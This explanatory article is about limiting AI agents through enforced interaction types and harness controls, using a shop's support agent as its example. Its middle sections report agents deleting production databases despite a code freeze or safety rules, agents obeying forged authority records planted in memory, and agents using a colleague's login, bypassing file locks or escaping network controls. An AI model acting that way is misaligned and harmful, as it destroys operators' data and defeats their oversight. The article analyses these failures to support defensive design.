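# Limiting what an AI agent can change by fixing the type of interaction

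## What an agent can change and the three types of interaction

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly requesting actions and reading their results. Companies use agents to write and test code, search records, answer customers and make payments. The model produces only text. Ordinary software called the harness reads that text, runs the operations named in it and returns the results. The harness's developers can therefore decide in advance which changes the agent may make during a task and program the harness to block the rest.

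One way to make that decision is to choose an interaction type, a fixed form of workflow that determines which lasting changes can occur while it runs. In a read-only interaction, the agent can look things up and answer, but cannot alter anything the designer has chosen to protect. In a transactional interaction, it proposes a defined change, which takes effect either as a whole, after passing checks, or not at all. In an iterative interaction, it acts, reads the result and acts again, within set limits. Software or credentials outside the model enforce these restrictions, whatever the model outputs. The alternative is restraint, where the agent is able to take an action but does not, because of its training or instructions.

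For example, a small online kitchenware shop might use an agent for customer support. Most of the time, the agent looks up orders and answers questions, such as when a parcel will arrive. Occasionally a customer is owed a refund, and the agent issues that one refund. After a busy holiday season, the shop has 120 unanswered complaints, and the agent works through them one by one, replying, paying any refund owed and closing the case. The lookups suit a read-only interaction, the single refund suits a transactional one, and the backlog suits an iterative one.

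### The agent loop

Suppose a customer writes that the £40 kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked. The harness first assembles the context, meaning everything the model will read: her message, the shop's instructions and a description of each available tool. The model then outputs a tool call, a request to run a named operation with given arguments, such as `find_order` with the number 4417. The harness runs the lookup and adds the order record to the context. The model then outputs either another tool call, perhaps for a £40 refund, or a final answer to the customer, which ends the loop.

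Coding agents work the same way. Kasper (2026), in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, writes that the harness's jobs include assembling the context, offering tools and interpreting the model's tool calls. (Copilot is GitHub's coding assistant, and Visual Studio Code, or VS Code, is Microsoft's code editor.) Visual Studio Code's *Understand tools in AI agents* gives the example of an agent fixing a failing test. The agent calls search and file-reading tools to find the relevant code, an editing tool to change it and a terminal tool to run the test, then uses the test's output to decide whether to repeat the process. According to GitHub's *Agent mode 101*, the tools have names such as `read_file`, `edit_file` and `run_in_terminal`.

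A tool call is only text until the harness acts on it. The model often runs on a different machine from the files. Visual Studio Code's *Choose an agent harness* explains that a session that edits files on a user's own computer can still send its model requests to a hosted service. A limit placed between the tool call and its execution therefore does not depend on the model following instructions. By contrast, Visual Studio Code's *Understand AI agents* warns that asking for an explanation "without making changes" guides the model but does not change its tools or permissions.

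A designer can limit what an agent changes in several places. The harness can leave a tool out of the set it offers and reject any call to a tool outside that set, or it can offer the tool and check every call. Visual Studio Code separates these two controls, so the agent can request any enabled tool, but permission checks determine whether the call goes ahead. Developers can also add their own checks through hooks (GitHub, 2026), which are pieces of code that run at set points in the agent's work and can block a command before it executes. Finally, the designer can restrict the agent's credentials. If the shop's agent reaches the order database through a read-only account, the database rejects a change even when a bug in the harness lets the call through.

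A check can accomplish more when the tools are narrower. A call to `find_order` can do only one thing, whereas a call to `run_in_terminal`, which the shop's agent doesn't have, can read a file, delete a directory or send data to a stranger. The harness has to interpret the command to determine which of these it would do.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, give the loop a formal description. At step i the agent is in a state sᵢ. Given the user's instruction, the model picks an action aᵢ; the action returns an observation, and from the observation the agent forms its next state. A whole run is then a trajectory,

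s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ,

with one action on each arrow. Their enforcement software takes the trajectory so far together with the planned action aᵢ, evaluates both against a set of rules before the action runs, and intervenes if the action would break one. In their example a user asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob. The rule fires on any transfer, tests whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if he is not, makes the agent wait for the user's confirmation.

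Their sᵢ is the agent's own picture of the situation, built from what its tools have returned, and it can be out of date. If a colleague refunded the kettle five minutes ago, the agent may still hold a record that shows no refund, so a check that protects the shop's money has to read the shop's ledger rather than the agent's summary of it. Their system also lets a rule respond to a risky action by stopping the agent, asking the user, running a predefined action, or having a language model examine the plan. The last option returns the decision to a model, so it is closer to restraint than to an enforced restriction.

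### State changes, and which of them the operator can undo

A state change is any lasting change to files, records, accounts or the outside world. By this definition, almost every tool call causes one, since even a lookup may add a line to a server's log. A designer therefore has to specify the protected state, which is the part of the world the restriction is meant to protect. For the shop, this is the order records, the refund ledger, the list of complaints, the bank balance and whatever the shop has told its customers.

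Changes differ in two ways that matter for the choice of restriction. A reversible change is one that the operator can undo by its own means, or by means it can count on; an irreversible one it cannot. An internal change stays within systems that the operator controls, while an external change reaches other people or their systems. The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
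|---|---|---|
| **Internal** | Marking a complaint as closed | Deleting a customer's order history when no backup exists |
| **External** | Asking the courier to hold a parcel, if the courier lifts holds on request | Emailing an apology to a customer |

A refund belongs in the bottom right cell once the money has gone out, because the shop can ask the customer to send it back but cannot take it. One tool call can also belong in two cells. For example, closing a complaint is a reversible change, but it also causes an irreversible one if the shop's software automatically emails the customer.

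A commit is the moment when a proposed change takes effect. Before the commit, a refund is a draft that the shop can discard. Rollback returns the state to what it was before a change, which works for the changes in the left-hand column of the table but not for those in the right. An invariant is a condition that must hold after every state change. The shop's most important invariant is that the refunds on an order never total more than the customer paid for it.

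Prompt injection happens when someone plants instructions in material the agent reads and the model follows them. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a typical case in which a user asks the agent about a public bug report, the report contains hidden instructions, and the model carries them out through tool calls. The security researcher who wrote the post found flaws in Copilot's chat extension, since addressed, that could have let an attacker steal access tokens or run code without the user's confirmation. The shop faces the same danger because anyone can file a complaint and the agent has to read it.

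### The three types, defined by the transitions they permit

Write S for the protected state before the agent does anything, and S′ for the state that a proposed change would produce.

A **read-only** interaction leaves the protected state S unchanged after every tool call, however many the agent makes. If a customer asks where her parcel is, the agent can search orders, read the courier's tracking data and look up the returns policy. It may give her a wrong answer, but it cannot cancel her order.

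A **transactional** interaction moves S to S′ only if every check passes on S′; otherwise the state remains S. The checks apply to the resulting state because a bad request can seem acceptable on its own. Suppose the shop has already refunded £15 on order 4417 for a late delivery, and the agent now proposes refunding £40 for the cracked kettle. The customer paid £40, so a rule that only compared the request with the price would allow it. But in S′ the ledger would show £55 refunded on a £40 order, which breaks the invariant, so the software discards the proposal, whether the agent misread the ledger or followed an instruction that someone had planted in a complaint. The payment, the ledger entry and the new order status either all happen or none of them does. Guaranteeing this takes extra work when an outside party such as a bank is involved.

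An **iterative** interaction permits a sequence of changes,

S₀ → S₁ → … → Sₙ,

under limits of three kinds. Each step must lie within a fixed scope of operations and records; the number of steps n must not exceed a maximum; and running totals, such as money spent, must stay under a ceiling. For the backlog the shop might let the agent touch only the 120 listed complaints, handle each one once and refund at most £50 on any of them. Those limits alone would still allow 120 × £50 = £6,000 to leave the account. A ceiling of £1,000 on the whole run closes that hole, and the harness has to keep the sum, since a model can lose count over a long task.

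The types differ in the state changes they allow, not in how many times the agent goes round the loop. An agent in a transactional interaction may read twenty records before it proposes its one refund. The types can also combine. Each refund in the backlog can be a transaction with its own checks, and the iterative interaction then differs from the transactional one in what remains after a failure. If the single refund fails, the shop is back at S. But if the harness halts the backlog run after 70 complaints, the shop has to continue from S₇₀, where 70 customers have their replies and some have their refunds.

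### Copilot's ask, edit and agent modes

This three-part classification is convenient, and no standards body has issued it, but a widely used product had something close to it. GitHub's *Copilot ask, edit, and agent modes* describes the three modes as of 2025. In ask mode, Copilot answered questions and did not change the code. In edit mode, the user picked the files and described the change, and Copilot drafted it and showed a diff (a comparison of the old and new text) before saving anything. In agent mode, Copilot chose the files itself, applied its edits without waiting for approval and kept going until it had finished the task, though it still checked with the user about risky commands.

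Ask mode is the closest match. Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot plan mode* describes it as having read-only access to the workspace and never writing or executing anything. Edit mode is a looser match for a transactional interaction. According to GitHub's guide to chat in code editors, the user accepts or discards the edits for each file, so a change that spans five files can end up applied to only three. The check is also a person reading a diff, so its quality depends on how patient that person is. A transactional interaction can include human approval too, but it needs a defined change that is applied or rejected as a whole.

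Agent mode lacks most of the limits that make an iterative interaction a restriction. According to Microsoft, its loop runs until it reaches the goal or meets an ambiguity it cannot resolve, and neither condition caps steps or totals. GitHub's description of the modes also says that agent mode might touch a file the user thought was off limits. Approval does restrict agent mode, but it is a separate setting. GitHub (2026) lists three permission levels for a session, named Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot, and under Autopilot agents approve their own actions. A user can also type `/yolo` into the chat, which skips every confirmation prompt, according to Visual Studio Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026). Approval is therefore not part of a fixed interaction type, since a user can switch it off in the middle of a task.

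Of these modes, ask and agent still exist, but edit mode has largely gone. Version 1.110 of Visual Studio Code, released on 4 March 2026, hid edit mode by default on the grounds that agent mode could now do everything edit mode could, though users could restore it with a setting. GitHub marked edit mode as deprecated in its plugin for JetBrains editors on 11 March (GitHub, 2026) and announced its removal on 13 May (GitHub, 2026). It is less clear whether edit mode has also been permanently removed from Visual Studio Code. The software news site NT Compatible reported that version 1.125 would remove it, but the release notes for that version, published on 17 June, do not mention edit mode (Visual Studio Code, 2026).

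GitHub's guide now lists agent, plan and ask modes for Visual Studio Code. Plan mode researches a task with read-only tools and drafts a plan, and no code changes until the user approves it and agent mode takes over. The user now approves a plan that leaves open exactly which lines the agent will write, whereas edit mode showed the finished change. Other products divide the modes differently. Zed, a rival editor, ships with profiles called Write, Ask and Minimal. Minimal uses no project tools, while an "ask" profile in Zed's settings has file reading and text search turned on and the terminal and file editing turned off. JetBrains lists both an agent mode and a read-only plan mode for Copilot in its own AI Assistant.

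A mode's name is therefore a poor guide to what the software enforces. Since version 1.110 of Visual Studio Code, ask mode has been based on a custom agent definition, which specifies tools, a prompt and a model, and users can write their own version with different tools. Enforcement also depends on which harness is running, and switching between ask and agent does not change that. The older "Local" harness, due for removal by February 2027, does not apply certain sandbox and permission rules that the newer Copilot harness enforces.

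## Telling an agent not to act compared with making the action impossible

The kitchenware shop could stop its agent from paying refunds by writing "do not issue refunds" into the agent's instructions, which relies on restraint, or by taking away the refund tool, which is an enforced restriction. Instructions take little effort to write and often work. Experiments from 2026 give some idea of how often they fail, and two companies have lost data because of such failures.

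### An experiment with 507 tools

The independent researcher Uppala (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Prompts Don't Protect*. The experiment used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an agent get a list of tools from a server and then call them. Uppala collected descriptions of 507 tools from services such as the payment company Stripe and tagged each one with a domain, such as payments, analytics or messaging. Each agent had permission to use the tools in one domain.

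Uppala then wrote 200 tasks in which the tool that best fit the request belonged to a domain the agent had no permission to use. Fifty tasks named the forbidden operation, fifty only implied it, fifty included a claim of special authority, and fifty started with a harmless request before moving on to a forbidden one. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and process an urgent $5,000 refund.

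Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the model received all the tools from both domains (between 71 and 182) and no guidance about which ones it could use. In the second, it received the same tools, and its prompt included an allowlist that named every permitted tool and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy (software that sits between the agent and the tools) removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

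| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The third condition guarantees the zeros. A model scores a violation by choosing a tool from the forbidden domain, and the proxy left no such tools on its list, so even a model that ignored every instruction would have scored zero. The proxy itself needs checking, including whether someone has tagged every tool correctly. It also checks each call as it arrives, because a model can output the name of a tool that was never on its list. Filtering the list is fast, taking a median of about 1.5 milliseconds on a single local machine. But Uppala notes that the proxy offers no protection if an attacker steals the key that signs agents' identities or plants false tool descriptions on the server, or if the agent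 passes its task to another agent with wider permissions.

The middle column is more informative about restraint. The allowlist almost eliminated Llama's violations but barely reduced Qwen's. Haiku committed violations most often in tasks involving claims of authority, in 22% of them despite the allowlist, and in none of the tasks that began harmlessly. Even Llama's 4% matters to an operator because small failure rates add up when an agent takes many steps.

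The 48–68% range in the first column comes from the condition with no instruction, so it does not measure disobedience, although the paper's abstract presents it as what happens "even when explicitly instructed not to". The allowlist figures have weaknesses too. Uppala tried only one prompt template and three models, all small by 2026 standards. The set-up also forced the model to call a tool every time, so a model that would have declined the fake finance chief's request had to choose between a forbidden tool that fitted the request and a permitted one that did not. This probably raised the violation rates.

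A second test let the models decide whether to call a tool. It used 140 harmless requests that the agent's permitted tools could satisfy and 100 that they could not. For those 100, the right response was usually to call no tool.

| Model | Harmless requests completed: no guidance | Allowlist | Proxy | Impossible requests with no tool call: allowlist | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 13% | 29% |
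| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% | 35% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% | 99% | 99% |

On harmless work, the proxy never blocked a permitted call, but Qwen completed fewer requests with the shorter tool list than with the full one, while Llama completed more. Removing tools evidently changes how a model chooses among the remaining ones, and a designer cannot assume it will help. Haiku's low scores may partly reflect replies that asked for clarification, since the test counted only exact successes. Haiku also called no tool for 99 of the 100 impossible requests, with or without the proxy. Those requests were not designed to tempt it, but the result suggests that some of its earlier violations occurred because it was required to call a tool.

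### Forged claims of authority

A claim like the fake finance chief's is difficult for a model to judge because it arrives in the same text as the operator's instructions. The model can assess whether the claim is plausible, but it cannot check who wrote it. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) studied how models respond in this position, using an agent with a tool that deletes all the files in a workspace. The agent's stored memory contained a forged record that claimed authority and ordered a clean-up. The deletions were simulated.

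In the first version of the study, from August 2026, one model, GPT-4.1-mini, appeared to recognize the forgery in 98.7% of trials and to delete the files anyway in 99.3%. Leong withdrew that reading in October. The original method had searched the responses for words such as "fabricated", and it mostly matched sentences saying that nothing suggested a fabrication. When Leong repeated the test and had two other models judge the full responses, GPT-4.1-mini almost never called the claim false. It treated the record as plausible and went ahead with the deletion.

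Leong also ran a new version on ten models, with 150 trials per model in each condition. When not asked to examine the record first, four models deleted the files every time, four did so in 15 to 40 trials, and the two Claude models never did. When asked for an analysis first, seven of the ten never deleted anything. The other three accounted for 509 deletions, of which only 25 came with a statement that the claim was false or unverifiable. Many responses were identical, so those 25 amount to 12 distinct ones.

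The effect of wording should worry a designer more, because few people writing a prompt would expect it to be so large. GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in 6 of 150 trials with one version of the request for analysis, and in all 150 with a longer version that ended by telling the model to proceed with its response to the user.

In most of these trials the instructions did not forbid deletion, but other tests included a rule against it. In one, the prompt told the agent that it had read-only access, but the deletion tool was still available and the user asked for a deletion. When a memory record stated that the agent's permissions had temporarily increased, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the deletion in 50 of 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 and GPT-5.5 in none. In a larger test of 15 models, with an explicit prohibition and 50 newly generated attack texts, the agent attempted the deletion in 132 of 7,500 trials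 (1.76%), and 120 of those attempts came from GPT-4.1-mini.

Most models therefore respected a clear rule most of the time, but one failed badly. The exact rates deserve some caution because Leong reached the commercial models through a gateway that did not confirm which version answered, no person audited the judges' verdicts, and the code and data are not public.

### Overreach without an attacker

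Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is trying to deceive them. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, define overeagerness as pursuing the user's goal through surprising and sometimes reckless actions that go beyond what a reasonable user would expect. Developers have reported this behavior in their own models. OpenAI, for example, described cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol, trying to keep a task running, did more than the user had authorized.

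This is hard to test because capable models often notice an artificial scenario and behave differently. Lim and Neo therefore started with 100 recorded sessions of real coding work from a public dataset. They cut each session partway through and had another model continue it by writing the user's messages and the results of the agent's tool calls. The agent under test wrote its own turns, for at most three exchanges, and a judge model scored only what the agent did after the cut. A judge model rated the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions, and the agent voiced suspicion of a test in only 5 of 900 audits.

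The 900 audits covered three models (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro) in three scenarios. In the first, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's login was available nearby. The agent used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. In the second, the user only asked questions, but the agent changed files in 6 to 31 sessions. In the third, the task required a change to a file that turned out to be locked, and the agent got around the lock in 87 to 94 sessions.

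An agent that meets a locked file may reasonably take the lock for a fault that needs fixing. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the third scenario with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. The rule reduced the rate of getting around the lock from around 90% to zero for two of the three models, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. This is good evidence for written rules, although zero in 100 sessions is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. It also shows how little the lock achieved by itself. An agent with enough permissions to remove a lock can treat removing it as one more step in the task, so a designer should not count such a lock as an enforced restriction.

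These rates come from a simulation with no real files or accounts. The model that continued the sessions and the one that judged them came from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which may have affected that model's results. The login scenario probably understates the problem, because in some sessions the agent never came across the colleague's login. The question scenario may overstate it, because the judge counted edits to comments and documents as well as to working code. The overreach was mostly mild, with the three models averaging between 1.38 and 1.53 on a severity scale from 1 to 10.

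### Two deletions of live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his posts, which Fortune reported, he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was supposed to change, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. He also published messages in which the agent admitted to violating his instructions and wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

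Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, the one a live application uses. In posts quoted by The Stack and NDTV, he called this unacceptable, said that backups existed, and promised a refund and an investigation. The number of records and the events of the freeze rest on Lemkin's account. The agent's explanation of its motives, which included panic, is even weaker evidence, because a model asked why it did something just generates more text, and this agent had already been wrong about the rollback.

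The deletion was possible because the freeze existed only as an instruction, and the agent could reach the live database while doing development work. Lemkin concluded that users of such products had no way to enforce a freeze. Replit responded by changing what the agent could reach. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes how the company separated the development database from the production one. According to Replit's documentation, later development changes don't directly modify live data. Masad also promised a planning-only mode, which SaaStr had listed among the missing safeguards.

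The second incident involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing changes. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single request, which deleted the production database and, as far as Crane could tell, all the backups on the same volume.

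Crane writes that the agent had safety rules, and he published its later admission that it had broken them. The most specific rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The rule doesn't mention databases, so it could only have helped if the agent had recognized, as most people would, that the same principle covers deleting one.

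*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume. It also explains that one request was enough because Railway's API, the interface that programs use, deleted volumes immediately and permanently, while its website allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion. People were also at risk. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer describes deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that such deletions are immediate and permanent.

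The two sides disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web domains and says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the option was not obvious during token creation. Either way, this token gave access to the whole account. They also disagree about the backups, which Abdelwahab says only appeared to be unavailable. Railway recovered the data, and Crane confirmed this on 27 April, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by then.

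Railway says the request carried a valid token, so requiring a login would not have stopped it, though a legal commentary published by Mondaq describes the request as unauthenticated. A proxy like Uppala's wouldn't have helped either, because the agent sent its request straight to Railway from a terminal. Either a token that could only manage domains or a delay before any deletion became final would have worked. Railway has since added the delay to its API.

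### The case for restraint

A weakness of enforced restrictions is that someone has to think of them in advance. Suppose a customer tells the kitchenware shop that her kettle gave her an electric shock. A £40 refund would pass every check on the ledger, and the agent has permission to close the complaint afterward. But other customers own the same kettle, so a sensible agent would leave the complaint open and alert a person. The designer of the refund checks probably never considered this case, so only the agent's judgment can cover it.

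Instructions are also more flexible than software limits. If a courier strike delays hundreds of parcels, the shop can tell its agent in one sentence not to promise delivery dates until the strike ends. Enforcing that in software would mean writing a check that recognizes a promised date in an email, then removing it when the strike ends. An agent restrained by instructions also keeps all its tools, so it can still handle an unusual request that a fixed workflow would reject.

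The third argument is that training may improve restraint. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. The evidence comes from the company's own tests, including a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex.

An outside test had the opposite result in a narrower setting. The UK's government-run AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out unauthorized attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it continued after an explicit statement that anything not listed was out of scope. OpenAI's usual safeguards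 were off, and the model may have realized that the targets were simulated. Both findings could be accurate, because a model can become more careful in ordinary coding work and less careful in security exercises. An average across many tasks is therefore weak evidence about the one an operator has in mind.

Progress can also reverse from one version to the next. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in September because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, summarizing an interview in *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model could carry on without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had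 done.

The same model had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that balancing persistence against staying in scope is difficult. This makes sense because an agent trained to overcome obstacles has to learn which ones are there on purpose. A new model can therefore be more capable and less restrained at once, so an operator's tests of the old model's restraint are weak evidence about the new one. A spending limit in the shop's payment software works the same way whichever model is running.

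### Why designers need both

Enforced restrictions can fail too, usually because they have a gap. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access got through a weakness in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. Crane also cites a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in how the editor enforced its plan mode.

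When an action is forbidden both by instruction and by software, harm requires two failures:

P(harm) = P(the agent attempts it) × P(the attempt succeeds).

If an agent attempted a forbidden action in one task out of 100, and one attempt in 1,000 found a gap in the restrictions, the action would succeed about once in 100,000 tasks. These numbers are invented, and the second rate also depends on the agent, because a persistent agent may try several routes and each is another chance to find a gap. In Lim and Neo's audits, one agent made six attempts to get past a locked file. Making an agent more restrained therefore lowers both rates.

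Leong's study shows that enforcement can block actions outside an agent's permissions, but preventing harm through permitted actions still depends on the agent's restraint. Besides testing models, Leong built software that checks the signature on every record before it reaches the model and compares every deletion with a token listing the files in scope. The software rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. None of the 83 attempts to delete files outside a token's scope succeeded, including 34 that used links pointing out of the permitted folder. Since these checks follow fixed rules, the results mainly confirm that the code worked as designed. In 42 other trials, the request came from someone with a valid token and concerned files within its scope. The agent deleted files in 31 of them, and the software didn't prevent this because it can't distinguish harm done through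 permitted actions from ordinary work.

OpenAI takes a similar view of its own models. *Path to Astra* sets a high standard for the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend) and calls the ability to detect and contain misaligned actions "a second layer of defense". After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI strengthened both its network controls and its alignment training.

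The shop's developers should enforce the £1,000 ceiling on refunds in software, because they can write it as a rule over the ledger and breaking it would lose the shop money it cannot recover. They should handle cases like the dangerous kettle in the instructions, by asking the agent to leave a complaint open and alert a person whenever someone may have been hurt. If the agent misses one of these cases, it still cannot pay out more than the ceiling.

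## Listing the possible changes and choosing an interaction type

Before the shop's developers can enforce a limit such as the £1,000 ceiling on refunds, they need to know everything the agent is able to change. An inventory gives them that, in this order:

1. List every tool the agent can call and every credential it can reach.
2. For each one, write down what it can read and what it can alter.
3. Mark each change as reversible or irreversible, and as internal or external.
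4. Group the tasks that need the same access.
5. Give each group the narrowest interaction type that can complete it, trying read-only first, then transactional, then iterative.

Credentials need their own entries because a credential often permits more than the tool that uses it. The shop's refund tool sends the payment company one kind of request, but the key it uses might also allow transfers to any bank account. The list should also include credentials the agent could find, since the PocketOS agent took its token from an unrelated file. For a coding agent with a terminal, that can mean every password and token on the machine. Each entry should record what the service lets the credential do, regardless of what its creator intended.

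### Why a tool's own label is not enough

Many tools arrive with labels that seem to complete the second and third steps already. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that Uppala's experiment used, the author of a tool can attach annotations describing its behavior. In a blog post of March 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describe four yes-or-no hints:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Value if the author leaves it out |
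|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can they destroy something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or systems? | Yes |

A harness that follows the defaults treats an unlabeled tool as dangerous. But setting `readOnlyHint` to true doesn't change what the tool's code does, and the maintainers point out that a server can declare itself read-only and still delete files. They say that annotations "aren't enforcement" and that a guarantee has to come from something like network controls or a sandbox.

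This position is unchanged in the current specification, released on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires client software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to annotations since the November 2025 version.

An honest annotation can also be wrong for a particular operator. Someone who writes a tool for closing complaints would reasonably mark it as non-destructive, without knowing that the shop's software emails the customer whenever a complaint closes. The shop's developers can draft the inventory from the annotations, but they then have to check what each tool does in their own systems.

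The specification does allow real enforcement. A server must apply access controls, and it may limit the tools it returns to those the caller's credentials permit. Requests sent over the web now also carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorize a call without parsing the rest of the request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). All three mechanisms depend on someone first deciding which tools a caller should have.

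### Recording the changes in a manifest

Someone needs to be responsible for the finished inventory. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control layer for agents that handle work such as insurance claims. The layer starts from a manifest, a register of every change that the agent's actions can make to a record. The manifest lists whether each change can be reversed and whether it binds an outside party. In the paper's example, running a clearance check on an application is internal and reversible, while binding a policy, which commits the insurer to provide cover, is external and irreversible.

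An engineer owns the manifest, and the agent cannot edit it. Otherwise, a model trying to finish a task could reclassify a payment as reversible, and the software would then apply weaker checks. When some doubt remains about whether the evidence supports an action, the control layer can let a reversible action go ahead under monitoring, but it sends an irreversible one to a person. The manifest also has an intermediate class, compensable, for changes that a later action can make up for.

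Bhadane and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the changes in the manifest. Whoever deploys the system therefore has to look for every other route to the same records, such as overnight batch jobs, administrators' consoles and old programs that still have a password. Each route has to go through the control layer or be recorded as ungoverned. At the shop, the owner's login to the payment company's website is one such route, even though the agent never uses it.

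### Grouping tasks by state footprint

The fourth step needs a rule for deciding which tasks belong together. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) offers one, called role derivation. The designer lists every process in the work and everything each process needs to read or write, called its state footprint. The designer then groups processes whose footprints substantially overlap and defines a role for each group. The role's footprint is the union of the footprints in the group. Finally, the designer checks each role and splits any that touches state its processes do not need.

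Suppose the shop applies this to the single refund and the complaints backlog. A refund needs the order, the refund ledger and the bank balance. The backlog needs all of those, plus the complaints and the ability to email customers. The overlap is large, so the procedure suggests one role for both. But if F₁ is the refund's footprint and F₂ the backlog's, the merged role has access to F₁ ∪ F₂, and an agent that only has to pay one refund also receives

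(F₁ ∪ F₂) \ F₁,

which here means access to other customers' complaints and the power to send emails.

Sterling's final check does not settle whether that is acceptable. A merged role always passes if the designer checks the processes as a group, since at least one process needs each item in the union. But if the designer checks each process separately, the role fails whenever two footprints differ. The designer therefore has to judge how much unneeded access to tolerate. For the shop, a second configuration of the same harness takes little work, so the two tasks should stay separate.

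Separating tasks has a drawback, because some rules span several groups. The backlog agent and the single-refund agent could each refund £40 on the same £40 order while staying within their own limits. Sterling calls an invariant local if its footprint lies within that of one worker, and cross-cutting if it touches the footprints of at least two. Sterling's Agentic Redux architecture enforces cross-cutting invariants in a central component that can read the whole state. The shop's rule on total refunds is cross-cutting, so the check belongs at the ledger, which both agents' refunds have to pass through.

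Sterling encountered the same problem in medical billing. One agent sees the reasons for ordering a drug test, another sees past claims, and a third tracks how long the patient has gone without a positive result. An Arizona health program covers up to three detailed tests in 90 days for a patient with at least 90 days of abstinence, but no more than one every seven days after a recent positive result. If a preliminary test has just detected opioids, a billing agent with yesterday's record will wrongly expect the program to pay for a second detailed test that week.

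Sterling has used the wider method on seven problem areas and reports that language models derive roles well. This is one designer's experience, and it doesn't include a comparison with other methods. An engineer should still check the roles a model proposes.

### The shop's inventory

The table applies the procedure to the shop's eight tools. When a tool makes several changes, the fourth column gives the one hardest to undo.

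| Tool | Reads | Alters | Kind of change | Interaction types that include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find_order` | Orders, refund ledger | Nothing | None | All three |
| `read_policy` | Returns policy | Nothing | None | All three |
| `track_parcel` | Courier's tracking data | Nothing | None | Read-only, iterative |
| `read_complaint` | Complaints | Nothing | None | Iterative |
| `issue_refund` | Order, refund ledger | Bank balance, refund ledger, order status | Irreversible, external | Transactional, iterative |
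| `send_reply` | Complaint, customer's email address | What the shop has told the customer | Irreversible, external | Iterative |
| `close_complaint` | Complaint | Complaint's status | Reversible, internal | Iterative |
| `hold_parcel` | Courier's tracking data | The delivery | Reversible if the courier lifts holds, external | None |

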